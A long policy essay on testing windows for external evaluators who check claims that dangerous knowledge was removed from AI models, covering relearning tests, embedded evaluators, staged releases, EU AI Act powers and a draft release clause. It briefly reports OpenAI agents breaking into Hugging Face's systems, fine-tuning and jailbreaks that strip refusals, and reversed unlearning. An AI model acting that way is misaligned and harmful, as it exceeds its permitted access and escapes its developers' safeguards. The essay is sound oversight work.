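A longer window delays a release only by the days that fall after the model would otherwise have been ready, but developers can still object to that delay. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss by more than three weeks when it wanted further tests, so developers can sometimes absorb a delay of that length. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members more room than a fixed number of days would. Requiring three months of testing for every small update to a served model would be excessive. The case for accepting a delay is strongest when the weights will be public and the developer relies on knowledge removal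 to make the release safe.

### Preparing before access begins

Before getting access, an evaluator can prepare the questions, the training text and the control, and try out the attack code on an open-weight model of similar size. To prepare well, the evaluator needs to know the model's architecture, what the developer removed and how. Under the Code, evaluation teams should receive relevant information where appropriate, including training data, test sets and past evaluation results.

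The developer and the evaluator also need to agree on whether the claim is about the training data or the model's knowledge, because a relearning test can refute only a claim about the model. They can then decide in advance what result would refute the claim, such as a score on held-out facts at least ten points above the control's after a stated amount of training. The margin can't be too small, because with 868 questions the gap between two models' scores is uncertain by nearly five points.

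Negotiating the contract can take time too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence and legal protections. It also notes that every form of access an evaluator will need may be hard to foresee. Foreseeing them is especially likely to be hard in an adaptive search, where a failed attack may lead to one that needs different access. A contract that lets the evaluator request more access through a named contact could save days of renegotiation.

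### Set-up, staff time and security

Once access begins, the evaluator has to get accounts working, load the model or connect to its fine-tuning interface, and complete a short training run. Repeating one of the developer's own measurements is also worthwhile. If the scores differ, someone has to find out why before anyone can trust the other results. The agreement could start the testing window on the day the first training run succeeds, instead of the day the developer sends the passwords, so that technical faults during setup don't use up testing days.

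Set-up also takes the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have few people who know how to arrange secure access, and they may be busy. They suggest following a common standard to reduce the time both sides spend negotiating terms, and appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation. A longer window keeps the coordinator occupied for longer, but much of the developer's effort goes into opening access, so a 40-day window should take much less than twice the staff time of a 20-day one.

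Security is a more serious objection. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model may learn to get around its safeguards, and access to word probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use, including accounts that expire, activity logs, background checks and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators can also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

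MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a more technical solution, piloted by AVERI, an external evaluator, which tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google was not allowed to see. Hardware checks and agreed redactions in the code kept each side's material hidden from the other, but not everything could be verified, and the pilot still required some trust in Google. A relearning test would need similar protection for training runs as well as for prompts.

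Some security checks will make set-up longer. After incidents in third-party cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests, isolates them, handles credentials and decides when to stop them. These precautions are reasonable, but where possible they should use preparation time rather than testing time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from following up unexpected findings, which are the main reason for running an adaptive search.

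A developer about to publish a model's weights will reveal the architecture anyway, but it still has reason to worry that the model will leak early or that the evaluator's attack methods will become public. Those risks justify vetting the evaluator and controlling where files and notes are kept, but they are weak reasons to refuse a few more weeks to an evaluator who already has access.

### A schedule for 5, 20 and 60 days

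The following example is illustrative. It assumes that the evaluator has finished all the preparation and needs:

- 4 days for set-up, including the fixed relearning tests;
- 3 days for each adaptive round;
- 3 days for the report.

The fixed tests take up the last two days of set-up. That is enough time for the small set of runs estimated earlier for a model of about 7 billion parameters. For a much larger model, the evaluator would need more hardware or more days.

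In each adaptive round, the evaluator spends the first day designing an attack and writing the code, then runs the training overnight. On the second day, the evaluator grades the answers and works out why the attack failed, and on the third, repeats any results that look promising or suspicious. The earlier estimate of one round per working day assumed only small changes to existing code, whereas three days leave time for a new idea and some mistakes.

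If W is the number of business days in the window, the number of complete rounds is:

rounds = (W − 4 − 3) ÷ 3, rounded down

The last column of the table sets aside another three days to repeat the most important tests on the final checkpoint.

| Window in business days | Days left after set-up and report | Adaptive rounds | Rounds with final reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
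| 15 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| 60 | 53 | 17 | 16 |

In a 20-day window, set-up ends on day 4, four rounds take up days 5 to 16, and the evaluator writes the report on days 18 to 20. Only day 17 is spare, so a two-day fault in the fine-tuning interface would leave time for only three rounds.

Set-up and reporting take seven days whether the window is 10, 20 or 60 days long. Extending the window from 20 days to 60 therefore allows more than four times as many rounds, while shortening it to 10 reduces the number of rounds from four to one.

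The numbers depend heavily on how long a round takes. The 20-day window would allow 13 rounds if each took one day, but only two if each took five. An evaluator can estimate this better by timing a practice round on an open-weight model before access begins.

A round can contain many tries, so the evaluator has to work out separately how many tries it takes to find a rare weakness.

### What more staff and hardware can shorten

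The Code calls on developers to provide enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and adequate staffing and engineering support. These resources can make a short window more useful, but they help much more with some steps than with others.

| Step | More GPUs | More staff |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Little effect | Some effect, mainly if the developer's engineers help |
| Fixed tests | Shorter, because the runs can happen at once | Little effect |
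| Adaptive rounds | More variants in each round | More lines of attack at once, but little faster progress on any one of them |
| Grading | Faster if another model grades the answers | Faster if experts have to read them |
| Final reruns | Shorter | Little effect |
| Report | No effect | Slightly faster if someone writes while others test |

Using more GPUs to cut a training run from nine hours to one would save little time in the example, because the run happens overnight, when nobody is waiting for it.

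A second team could double the number of attacks in a 20-day window from four to eight, but each team could still revise its approach only three times. Neither team would find an attack that needs five revisions to work, unless they happened to share the right discoveries. One team with 60 days could make up to 16 revisions. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of staff in short and long windows, so their comparison can't show how far extra staff would make up for a shorter window.

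Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can give evaluators little time could partly compensate by giving them more information about the model, but they also note that evaluators in a brief window are unlikely to have time to read and use much extra material. For an adaptive search, a short list of the attacks the developer has already tried would probably be most useful, because it would save the evaluator from repeating them.

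### Refuted, not refuted or no verdict

Before testing begins, the evaluator should tell the developer which verdicts the window can support. A removal claim can be refuted, not refuted at a stated budget, or left without a verdict, and none of these outcomes certifies that the knowledge is gone.

| Conditions | If the tests recover the knowledge | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days, with fine-tuning | Refuted | No verdict |
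| 20 business days, with fine-tuning | Refuted | Not refuted by the fixed tests and up to 4 rounds |
| 60 business days, with fine-tuning | Refuted | Not refuted by the fixed tests and up to 17 rounds |
| Any length, questions only | Refuted, if an answer reveals the knowledge | No verdict |

A refutation needs the least time. In the example, the fixed tests finish on day 4. If the model has recovered held-out facts far faster than the control, the evaluator can send the developer a short notice with the evidence on day 5 and write the full report later. Even a window of five business days is therefore useful, provided the evaluator is well prepared and the developer is willing to act on bad news so close to the release.

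When the claim survives, the budget has to be part of the verdict. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls on evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools, the methods they used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks they made on the results. For knowledge removal, the resources would include the number of training runs, the amount and kind of text, the GPU-hours and the number of adaptive rounds. A verdict might read:

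*Checkpoint 7 was not refuted after 4 adaptive rounds and 160 training runs of up to 300 million tokens each. The best attack reached 33% on held-out facts, compared with 31% for the control.*

These numbers are invented, but a reader could judge from a statement like this whether a likely attacker would do more than the evaluator did. If the evaluator wrote only that "testing found no evidence of the removed knowledge", the reader couldn't tell whether the testing was one afternoon of questions or three months of attacks.

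An evaluator with five days could also accurately report that the fixed tests failed to refute the claim, but without an adaptive round this is very weak evidence, as the history of TAR and RepNoise shows. Reporting "no verdict" and publishing the fixed results separately makes it harder for anyone to present them as a pass.

Twenty days allow four rounds, which is enough for a useful verdict but not many for an open-weight model that others can attack for years. If the developer's case for release depends on the knowledge removal, 60 days would be a more reasonable starting point. That is twelve weeks, somewhat less than the four months between the publication of TAR and the paper that found its weaknesses. Twenty days may well be enough for a served model, or for an open-weight model that would be acceptable even with the knowledge restored.

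"No verdict" is also the right answer when the evaluator has enough days but lacks something else the test needs. For example, the fine-tuning interface may have failed, or the evaluator may have neither a suitable control nor held-out facts to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

Apollo gave no formal assessment from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, which concerned deceptive behaviour rather than removed knowledge. According to the dates in miclchen's list, Apollo had at most eight business days before the release. In the illustrative schedule, set-up and reporting would leave one of those days, too little time for an adaptive round. The dates alone do not show that Apollo withheld an assessment because it lacked time.

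Apollo's decision not to give an assessment was more informative than a vague statement that it had found nothing alarming. Readers may still see an evaluator's name in a system card and assume that the model passed. An evaluator can guard against this by agreeing beforehand that any mention of its work will include its verdict or say that it did not reach one.

### When the weights change late

Dividing the window mostly resolves the remaining objection to a long one, which is that the tested checkpoint may differ too much from the released model. The evaluator searches for weaknesses on a near-final checkpoint, then repeats the most important tests once the developer has frozen the weights. In the example, the reruns and the report take three days each, so the developer would have to freeze the weights six business days before release. The evaluator would have time for one fewer adaptive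 round, whether the window is 20 or 60 days.

Evaluators should first check whether the weights have changed since testing. The developer can give them a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if the files do. If the developer has only added an output filter or rewritten the model's standing instructions, the weights are the same and the relearning results still apply. After an open-weight release, anyone can compute the fingerprint of the published files and compare it with the one in the evaluator's report. Storing the weights at lower precision also changes the fingerprint. Since lower precision can weaken safeguards, the evaluator should test the format that the developer plans to publish.

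How much to repeat depends on what changed:

| Late change | What the evaluator has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Only filters or instructions outside the model | Tests of the whole served system, but no relearning tests |
| A small amount of further training on unrelated material | The fixed relearning tests and the strongest attacks found so far |
| New unlearning, or a repair for a weakness the evaluator found | The fixed tests, all the earlier attacks and a new adaptive search |

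The evaluator can reuse the trained control if the training text and settings stay the same, and can usually reuse the earlier attack code too. Repeating known attacks therefore takes mostly GPU time. Only a new search needs many more days of the evaluator's attention.

A repair late in the window is especially hard to evaluate. Suppose the evaluator refutes the claim on day 10 of a 20-day window and the developer supplies a repaired model at the end of day 14. The three days left before the report are enough to repeat the old attacks but not to search for new ones. The evaluator can report that the claim was refuted for the first model and that the known attacks no longer work on the second. But a slightly different attack might still work, so the repaired model gets no verdict unless the developer extends the window.

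The Code's test for treating a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one does not normally justify skipping the reruns, because the developer must already have released the earlier model or finished assessing it, and the checkpoint is still under evaluation. The test also requires that the new model score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and that there be no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

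Matching benchmark scores would be poor evidence that two checkpoints resist retraining equally well, since Rosati and colleagues changed how quickly a model relearned a subject without changing any of its outputs. If the evaluator has no time to rerun the test, the verdict applies only to the checkpoint they tested.

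## Starting earlier, releasing in stages and testing after release

A developer can give evaluators more time without holding back a finished model for 60 business days. It can let them start during training, release the model to a few users first, or rely on testing that continues after release. Weaknesses are easier to fix when evaluators find them earlier.

### Testing checkpoints during training

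An evaluator can start testing a model trained on filtered data long before training ends, because the data is filtered from the beginning. Suppose the developer shares a checkpoint from a third of the way through pretraining. If brief retraining brings back facts about the filtered subject that the retraining text did not contain, the filter probably missed some documents. The developer can then fix the filter and restart pretraining, having lost a third of the computation instead of all of it.

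Developers usually apply unlearning long after an early checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint can't show how well the unlearning works. Early access can still save time. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate requires retraining both the original model and the unlearned one, so an evaluator who gets the original early can finish that half of the comparison before the unlearned version arrives.

Tests on early checkpoints don't measure the effect of later training. A half-trained model that resists relearning may resist it less by the end of training, since a more capable model may learn new material faster. If an early result is reassuring, the evaluator therefore has to repeat the test on the final checkpoint. A bad result is useful immediately because it gives the developer time to act.

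OpenAI already gives some outside testers early checkpoints. Those who test biological and cyber capabilities also get versions with and without safety mitigations, but they would need to be able to retrain the model to run a relearning test.

Evaluators have asked for access to the final model and the ability to fine-tune it since GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested versions of that model before its release in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from the time saying that ARC still needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgment" of the launched model's risky capabilities was possible.

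### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's organisation, with access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing external evaluators inside AI companies. It cites an incident from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Embedded evaluators could also test knowledge removal more easily, because they could examine the filtered documents, choose which checkpoints to test and use the developer's own training code, which would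 spare them much of the set-up work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those publicly.

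The restriction on architectural details would make a relearning test harder to prepare but would not necessarily prevent one, since an evaluator could start a training run through the company's tools without seeing every detail of the model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it.

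METR published two reports on 5 November, neither about knowledge removal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. If a developer redacted the report of a relearning test in the same way, readers might see the verdict but not the training budget or the scores, and would have little way to judge how hard the evaluator had tried to recover the removed knowledge.

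The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is worth having in public, but it became public 16 weeks after 15 July, and an evaluator of an open-weight model would need to tell the developer much sooner.

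SecureBio, the evaluator closest to hazardous knowledge, has much less access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of the company's three tiers, in which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

### OpenAI's four pilots

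OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the teams at both companies, using their announcements and the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and developer | Length | Subject | Stated access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No length | Risk assessments | Internal systems, without model architecture |
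| SecureBio at Anthropic | No length | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | No details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models and training checkpoints, with tools and compute |
| METR at OpenAI | No length | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints |
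| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, with tools and compute |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No length | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of model internals |

Goodfire's work comes closest to a test on weights, because its researchers examine what happens inside a model. But they are looking for undesired behaviour, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Apollo has training checkpoints and computing power, which might be enough to retrain a model. None of the published plans includes measuring how quickly removed knowledge comes back.

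OpenAI seems able to supply most of what a relearning test needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it gives assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. A developer that already shares these could add the test to the agreed scope without setting up a new kind of access.

Several safety researchers said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no agreed standards yet, that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that evaluators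 could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Training code matters more than the messages for a relearning test. METR's October proposal went further on this point. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted evaluators ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Conversations with staff would still help, because the people who built a filter or an unlearning method know which attacks they tried and which they skipped.

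The rules on publication could cause more trouble. Apollo can publish its methods, conclusions and limits. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce, however, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, an evaluator who disproved a claim that knowledge had been removed from an unreleased checkpoint could tell the developer but not the public.

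Working on site doesn't guarantee enough time either. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had only two days at OpenAI at first, and six in the end, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers.

### Opening a served model in stages

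A developer can also release a model to a small group first and let testing continue while that group uses it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1, which went only to approved partners in September 2026, although UK AISI was not among its pre-release testers. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to ordinary subscribers soon after. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

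During a restricted stage, evaluators can look for abilities that short tests missed and check whether filters and account rules work on real requests. If something goes wrong, the developer can withhold access from the next group. But partners mostly use a model for their own work, and someone has to retrain the weights to find out how they respond. A stage that lasts only a few days also adds little testing time, since an evaluator who starts on the first day may still be setting up when it ends.

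### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, a language model, in stages in 2019. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest version at first. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

In the meantime, OpenAI shared larger versions with outside research groups. One of them, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on material from four extremist ideologies and concluded that extremist groups could misuse the models by doing the same. OpenAI reported the finding when it released the largest version. This work could not show whether fine-tuning restores removed knowledge, because none had been removed from GPT-2. But the outside researchers had the weights and retrained them on their own data, which is more than the evaluators in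 recent known access windows could do.

In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the largest version of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI completed its nine-month staged release. Few people could copy a frontier model today, but a restricted stage can also become pointless if a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights only with researchers whose applications it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already copied the files.

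The restriction lasted five business days, too few for even one adaptive round in the illustrative schedule from the previous section. If Meta had planned to spend several weeks testing a removal claim while approved researchers used the weights, the leak would have ended the restricted stage before the evaluators finished.

Sending weights to many applicants is therefore close to releasing them, so a developer should finish the tests that could change its decision before sending them. It can still give a few evaluators access to the weights through its own servers, where it can log their work and no evaluator needs a complete copy.

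### The three weeks before Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral recently offered a model through an API before releasing its weights. It opened a preview of the 1-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). The weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

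The planned gap was 15 business days. In the illustrative schedule, that allows two adaptive rounds, or one if the evaluator repeats the main tests on the final checkpoint. The model uses 52 billion parameters per token, so by the formula given earlier, a long relearning run of 300 million tokens would take about 65 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, and longer in practice.

Outsiders did test the model during those weeks. Mistral worked with cybersecurity companies that tried it on finding, reproducing and repairing software vulnerabilities. One of them, the consultancy Booz Allen, compared it with other models on an internal test of source code analysis. Early testers also asked for more control over how long the model reasons. Stanciuc describes them only as governments and enterprises. There is no sign that any of these outsiders retrained the model to test its safeguards, or that Mistral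 had claimed to remove dangerous knowledge from it.

Mistral reports that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, up from about 95% for the preview. Both figures are for the model as Mistral supplies it, but fine-tuning can remove refusals, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of what a user with the weights could make the model do.

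The preview and the release were also different models. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. An evaluator who had tested the preview on 6 October would have had to repeat the important tests on the final weights.

Even if Mistral had frozen the weights and millions of people had used the preview, their questions could not have shown how well the model resists relearning, because asking a model questions does not change its weights. API users could have compared the two models in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment for years without finding out that one would relearn the language much faster.

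A fine-tuning API is of limited help to evaluators, because the developer may screen the training data, limit the number of steps or allow only a few settings. If an evaluator fails to restore the missing knowledge, those restrictions could be the cause, and they won't apply to people who download the weights. A successful attempt is easier to interpret, since someone with the weights can do at least as much.

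The API stage would be far more useful if selected evaluators got the final weights, or unrestricted fine-tuning, on the day the public got the preview. The developer could sell access to the model during testing, so each extra week would cost it less than a week's delay before any launch. The developer would have to keep the weights fixed and be willing to postpone publishing them.

### Testing weights after publication

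Once a developer publishes the weights, evaluators no longer need its permission to test the model, and no contract limits what they may publish. They can retrain the model as often as their budget allows, and they test the same files everyone else has.

CAISI used this freedom to test three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported the results on 30 September 2025. It compared the models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and tested their security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The jailbreaking test measured only whether the models refused. DeepSeek had not claimed to remove dangerous knowledge, and CAISI did not measure relearning.

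Academic researchers have tested published models that were supposed to lack hazardous knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models treated with the unlearning method RMU on only ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities. Their paper, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, appeared more than six months after RMU's developers introduced the method.

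The table shows these delays alongside the one for TAR. The dates for RMU and TAR are those of the papers that introduced them. The delays include the time researchers spent choosing a subject and writing.

| Model or method | Published | Later evaluation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 125 days |
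| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 40 days |
| RMU | 5 March 2024 | Łucki and colleagues, 26 September 2024 | 205 days |
| TAR | 1 August 2024 | Qi and colleagues, 10 December 2024 | 131 days |

Even the shortest delay, 40 days, is longer than any dated access window since 2024. Few people had a reason to misuse the research models, so the delay did little harm. With a frontier model, anyone could restore the knowledge during those months, before anybody had publicly shown how easy it was.

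Post-release testing also depends on someone choosing to do it. Song and colleagues could check 398 unlearned models partly because the models were public, but the unlearning targeted information about fictitious authors, not hazardous biology. The government could direct CAISI to test each important release, but CAISI had stopped publishing its research by late 2026, so other users of a model might not learn what it found.

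Model size is another obstacle. Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four GPUs, but retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. A common training method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so retraining all of a 1-trillion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes, or more than 80 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. Methods that train only a small number of added weights need much less memory, and many attackers would use them. An academic team that can afford only these methods can use them to refute a removal claim, but it can't rule out that full retraining would work better.

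Publishing a model also doesn't give evaluators everything they need. They may not know which documents the developer filtered out, and they rarely get the checkpoint from before unlearning. Developers could publish an earlier checkpoint for comparison, but for an unlearned model this would give everyone the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They could instead let selected evaluators use that checkpoint on a secure server.

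### What the European Commission can request

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can use this power to check whether a developer complies with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

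Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention weights. An ordinary API is not enough to test whether removed knowledge comes back, so a fine-tuning interface or a secure copy of the weights could reasonably count as appropriate technical means for that test. A developer could object that weights are not source code and are much more sensitive.

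The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for these evaluations to implementing rules. If those rules don't mention weights or fine-tuning, the Commission may have to argue for them in each case, and the evaluators would lose time. A request for access must set a deadline for the developer to provide it, but Article 92 sets no minimum length for the testing that follows.

The Commission can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its powers are more useful for obtaining what the developer has not released. Under Article 91, it can demand material such as records of the filtering and earlier test results. It might also seek the checkpoint from before unlearning, although a developer could dispute whether that counts as the same model.

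Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could comply within hours for a model it serves, but not for weights people have already downloaded.

### Remedies after a bad finding

The difference between served and published models is largest when an evaluator finds a fault after release.

| Remedy | Served model | Published weights |
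|---|---|---|
| Stop access | Ends use for everyone | Ends downloads from the developer, but not use of existing copies |
| Return to an earlier version | The developer switches all users | Users can keep the faulty version |
| Add filters or monitoring | Covers every request to the developer | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Repair the weights | The repaired model replaces the old one | Reaches only people who choose to download it |
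| Close accounts | Can shut out a known attacker | There may be no account to close |

OpenAI used several of these remedies on a model for long-running tasks that was available only to some of its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It could do this because every copy in use ran on its own systems.

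A repaired open-weight model is still worth publishing. Many people will switch to it, including companies that want to avoid harm and hosting services that serve thousands of users. Hosting sites can also take down the faulty version, which makes it harder to find. People who want the dangerous knowledge are the least likely to switch, and they may value the old version more once the fault is public.

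Developers and governments can also respond with safeguards outside the model. For example, if an open-weight model gives more help with biology than expected, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more strictly. Such measures protect against misuse of any model, but they take time to organise and cover only some routes to harm.

An evaluator also has to decide what to publish. With a served model, the evaluator can report the problem to the developer privately and wait for a repair before publishing the details. Waiting helps much less once the weights are published, because a repair won't reach the copies people already have. Users also need to know that they can't rely on the removal. The evaluator can tell them how much training brought the knowledge back, how long it took and how well the retrained model scored, without publishing the data and settings that would let others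 repeat the attack.

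## Making release wait for the audit

If the launch date is fixed, the developer can release the model even if external evaluators' access ends before they finish testing. Under a release condition, the developer does not release the model until a stated audit is complete. An audit here is an external evaluator's test of a developer's claim, such as the claim that it removed some dangerous knowledge from the model.

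### What a condition has to settle

A promise to release a model "only after external testing" commits the developer to very little. The developer could give an evaluator one afternoon with an early checkpoint, or release a model that failed the tests, and still keep the promise. To be usable, a condition has to include answers to eight questions before testing begins.

| Part | Question | What can happen without an answer |
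|---|---|---|
| Claim | What does the developer say about the model? | After a bad result, the developer says it only meant the training data |
| Weights | Which files does the audit cover? | The developer publishes a later checkpoint |
| Tests and budget | How much retraining, and how many adaptive rounds? | A few questions count as an audit |
| Evaluator | Who does the work, and who takes over if they can't? | The developer switches to a more lenient evaluator halfway through |
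| Completion | When is the work done? | The testing never ends, or the developer declares it finished early |
| Blocking result | Which result stops the release? | Both sides argue about the threshold after seeing the scores |
| Override | Who may release the model anyway? | The decision falls to whoever is responsible for the launch |
| Publication | What do outsiders learn, and when? | Readers see the evaluator's name and assume the model passed |

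The evaluator also has to be independent. In the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A fee for one audit need not create dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition.

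An audit is complete once the evaluator has done the agreed work and reported a verdict, but the model passes only if the result meets the standard set in advance. If release requires only a completed audit, a developer can publish the model's weights the day after an evaluator shows that the removed knowledge comes back within minutes. This condition is still better than none, because the developer and the public would know about the fault.

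### A draft clause for an open-weight model

The clause below is an example with invented numbers. It assumes the developer's case for release depends on knowledge removal, so it uses the 60-day window suggested earlier.

1. The developer claims that the model does not retain the removed knowledge. After further training on up to 300 million tokens of agreed text, the model should score less than 10 points above the agreed control on held-out facts.
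2. The audit covers the files whose digital fingerprints appear in the annex, in every format that the developer will publish.
3. The evaluator runs the agreed fixed tests and at least 12 adaptive rounds. It has 60 business days from its first successful training run, not counting days when the developer's systems are down.
4. Evaluator E does the work for a fee that is the same for every verdict. If E has not reported 15 business days after its window ends, Evaluator F receives E's records and has 20 business days to finish.
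5. The audit is complete when the evaluator has reported a verdict after doing this work, or after refuting the claim earlier.
6. The result is the largest gap between the model and the control that a repeat run confirms. A gap of 10 points or more refutes the claim. If the gap plus its margin of error is below 10 points, the verdict is "not refuted". Anything else is "no verdict". The developer may publish the weights only after a complete audit with the verdict "not refuted".
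7. Only an independent committee of the developer's board may allow publication after any other outcome. It must publish its reasons at least 20 business days before the weights.
8. The evaluator publishes the verdict, the budget and the scores on the day of release or within 30 business days of finishing, whichever comes first. This applies even if the developer cancels the release.

The 60-day schedule has room for 16 adaptive rounds and a set of final reruns, so requiring 12 rounds leaves about two weeks for delays. The 30 days in the last item come from the EU Code. Under the Code, when external evaluators test a model after its release, the developer's disclosure rules can't delay publication by more than 30 days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

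Some override is probably necessary, because nobody can foresee every reason for publishing a model, and a developer facing an absolute ban might not sign at all. This one is deliberately slow and public, so regulators and other outsiders have twenty business days to object while the developer can still change its mind.

Under this clause, the outcomes work as follows:

| Outcome | Complete? | Passed? | May the developer publish the weights? |
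|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget used, small gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge recovered on day 5 | Yes | No | Only with an override |
| Full budget used, unclear gap | Yes | No | Only with an override or a clearer result |
| Interface fails after half the rounds | No | No | Only with an override or after the rest of the work |

A developer could also avoid the condition by withdrawing the claim. This is sometimes legitimate. It would have been for gpt-oss, because OpenAI's case for release did not depend on its data filter. But the developer then has to show that the model is acceptable with the knowledge restored, for example by training it on the missing documents and testing what it can do. Without that requirement, item 1 would let a developer avoid the condition after a bad result just by withdrawing the claim.

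### A late audit, changed weights and an unclear result

If the audit is late because the developer's fine-tuning interface was down for eight days, item 3 adds those days to the window, which delays the release instead of reducing the evaluator's time. If Evaluator E is simply slow, Evaluator F takes over after 15 business days. Apart from delays caused by faults in the developer's own systems, the audit can then take at most 60 + 15 + 20 = 95 business days, or 19 weeks. If F fails too, the weights stay unpublished unless the board's committee intervenes.

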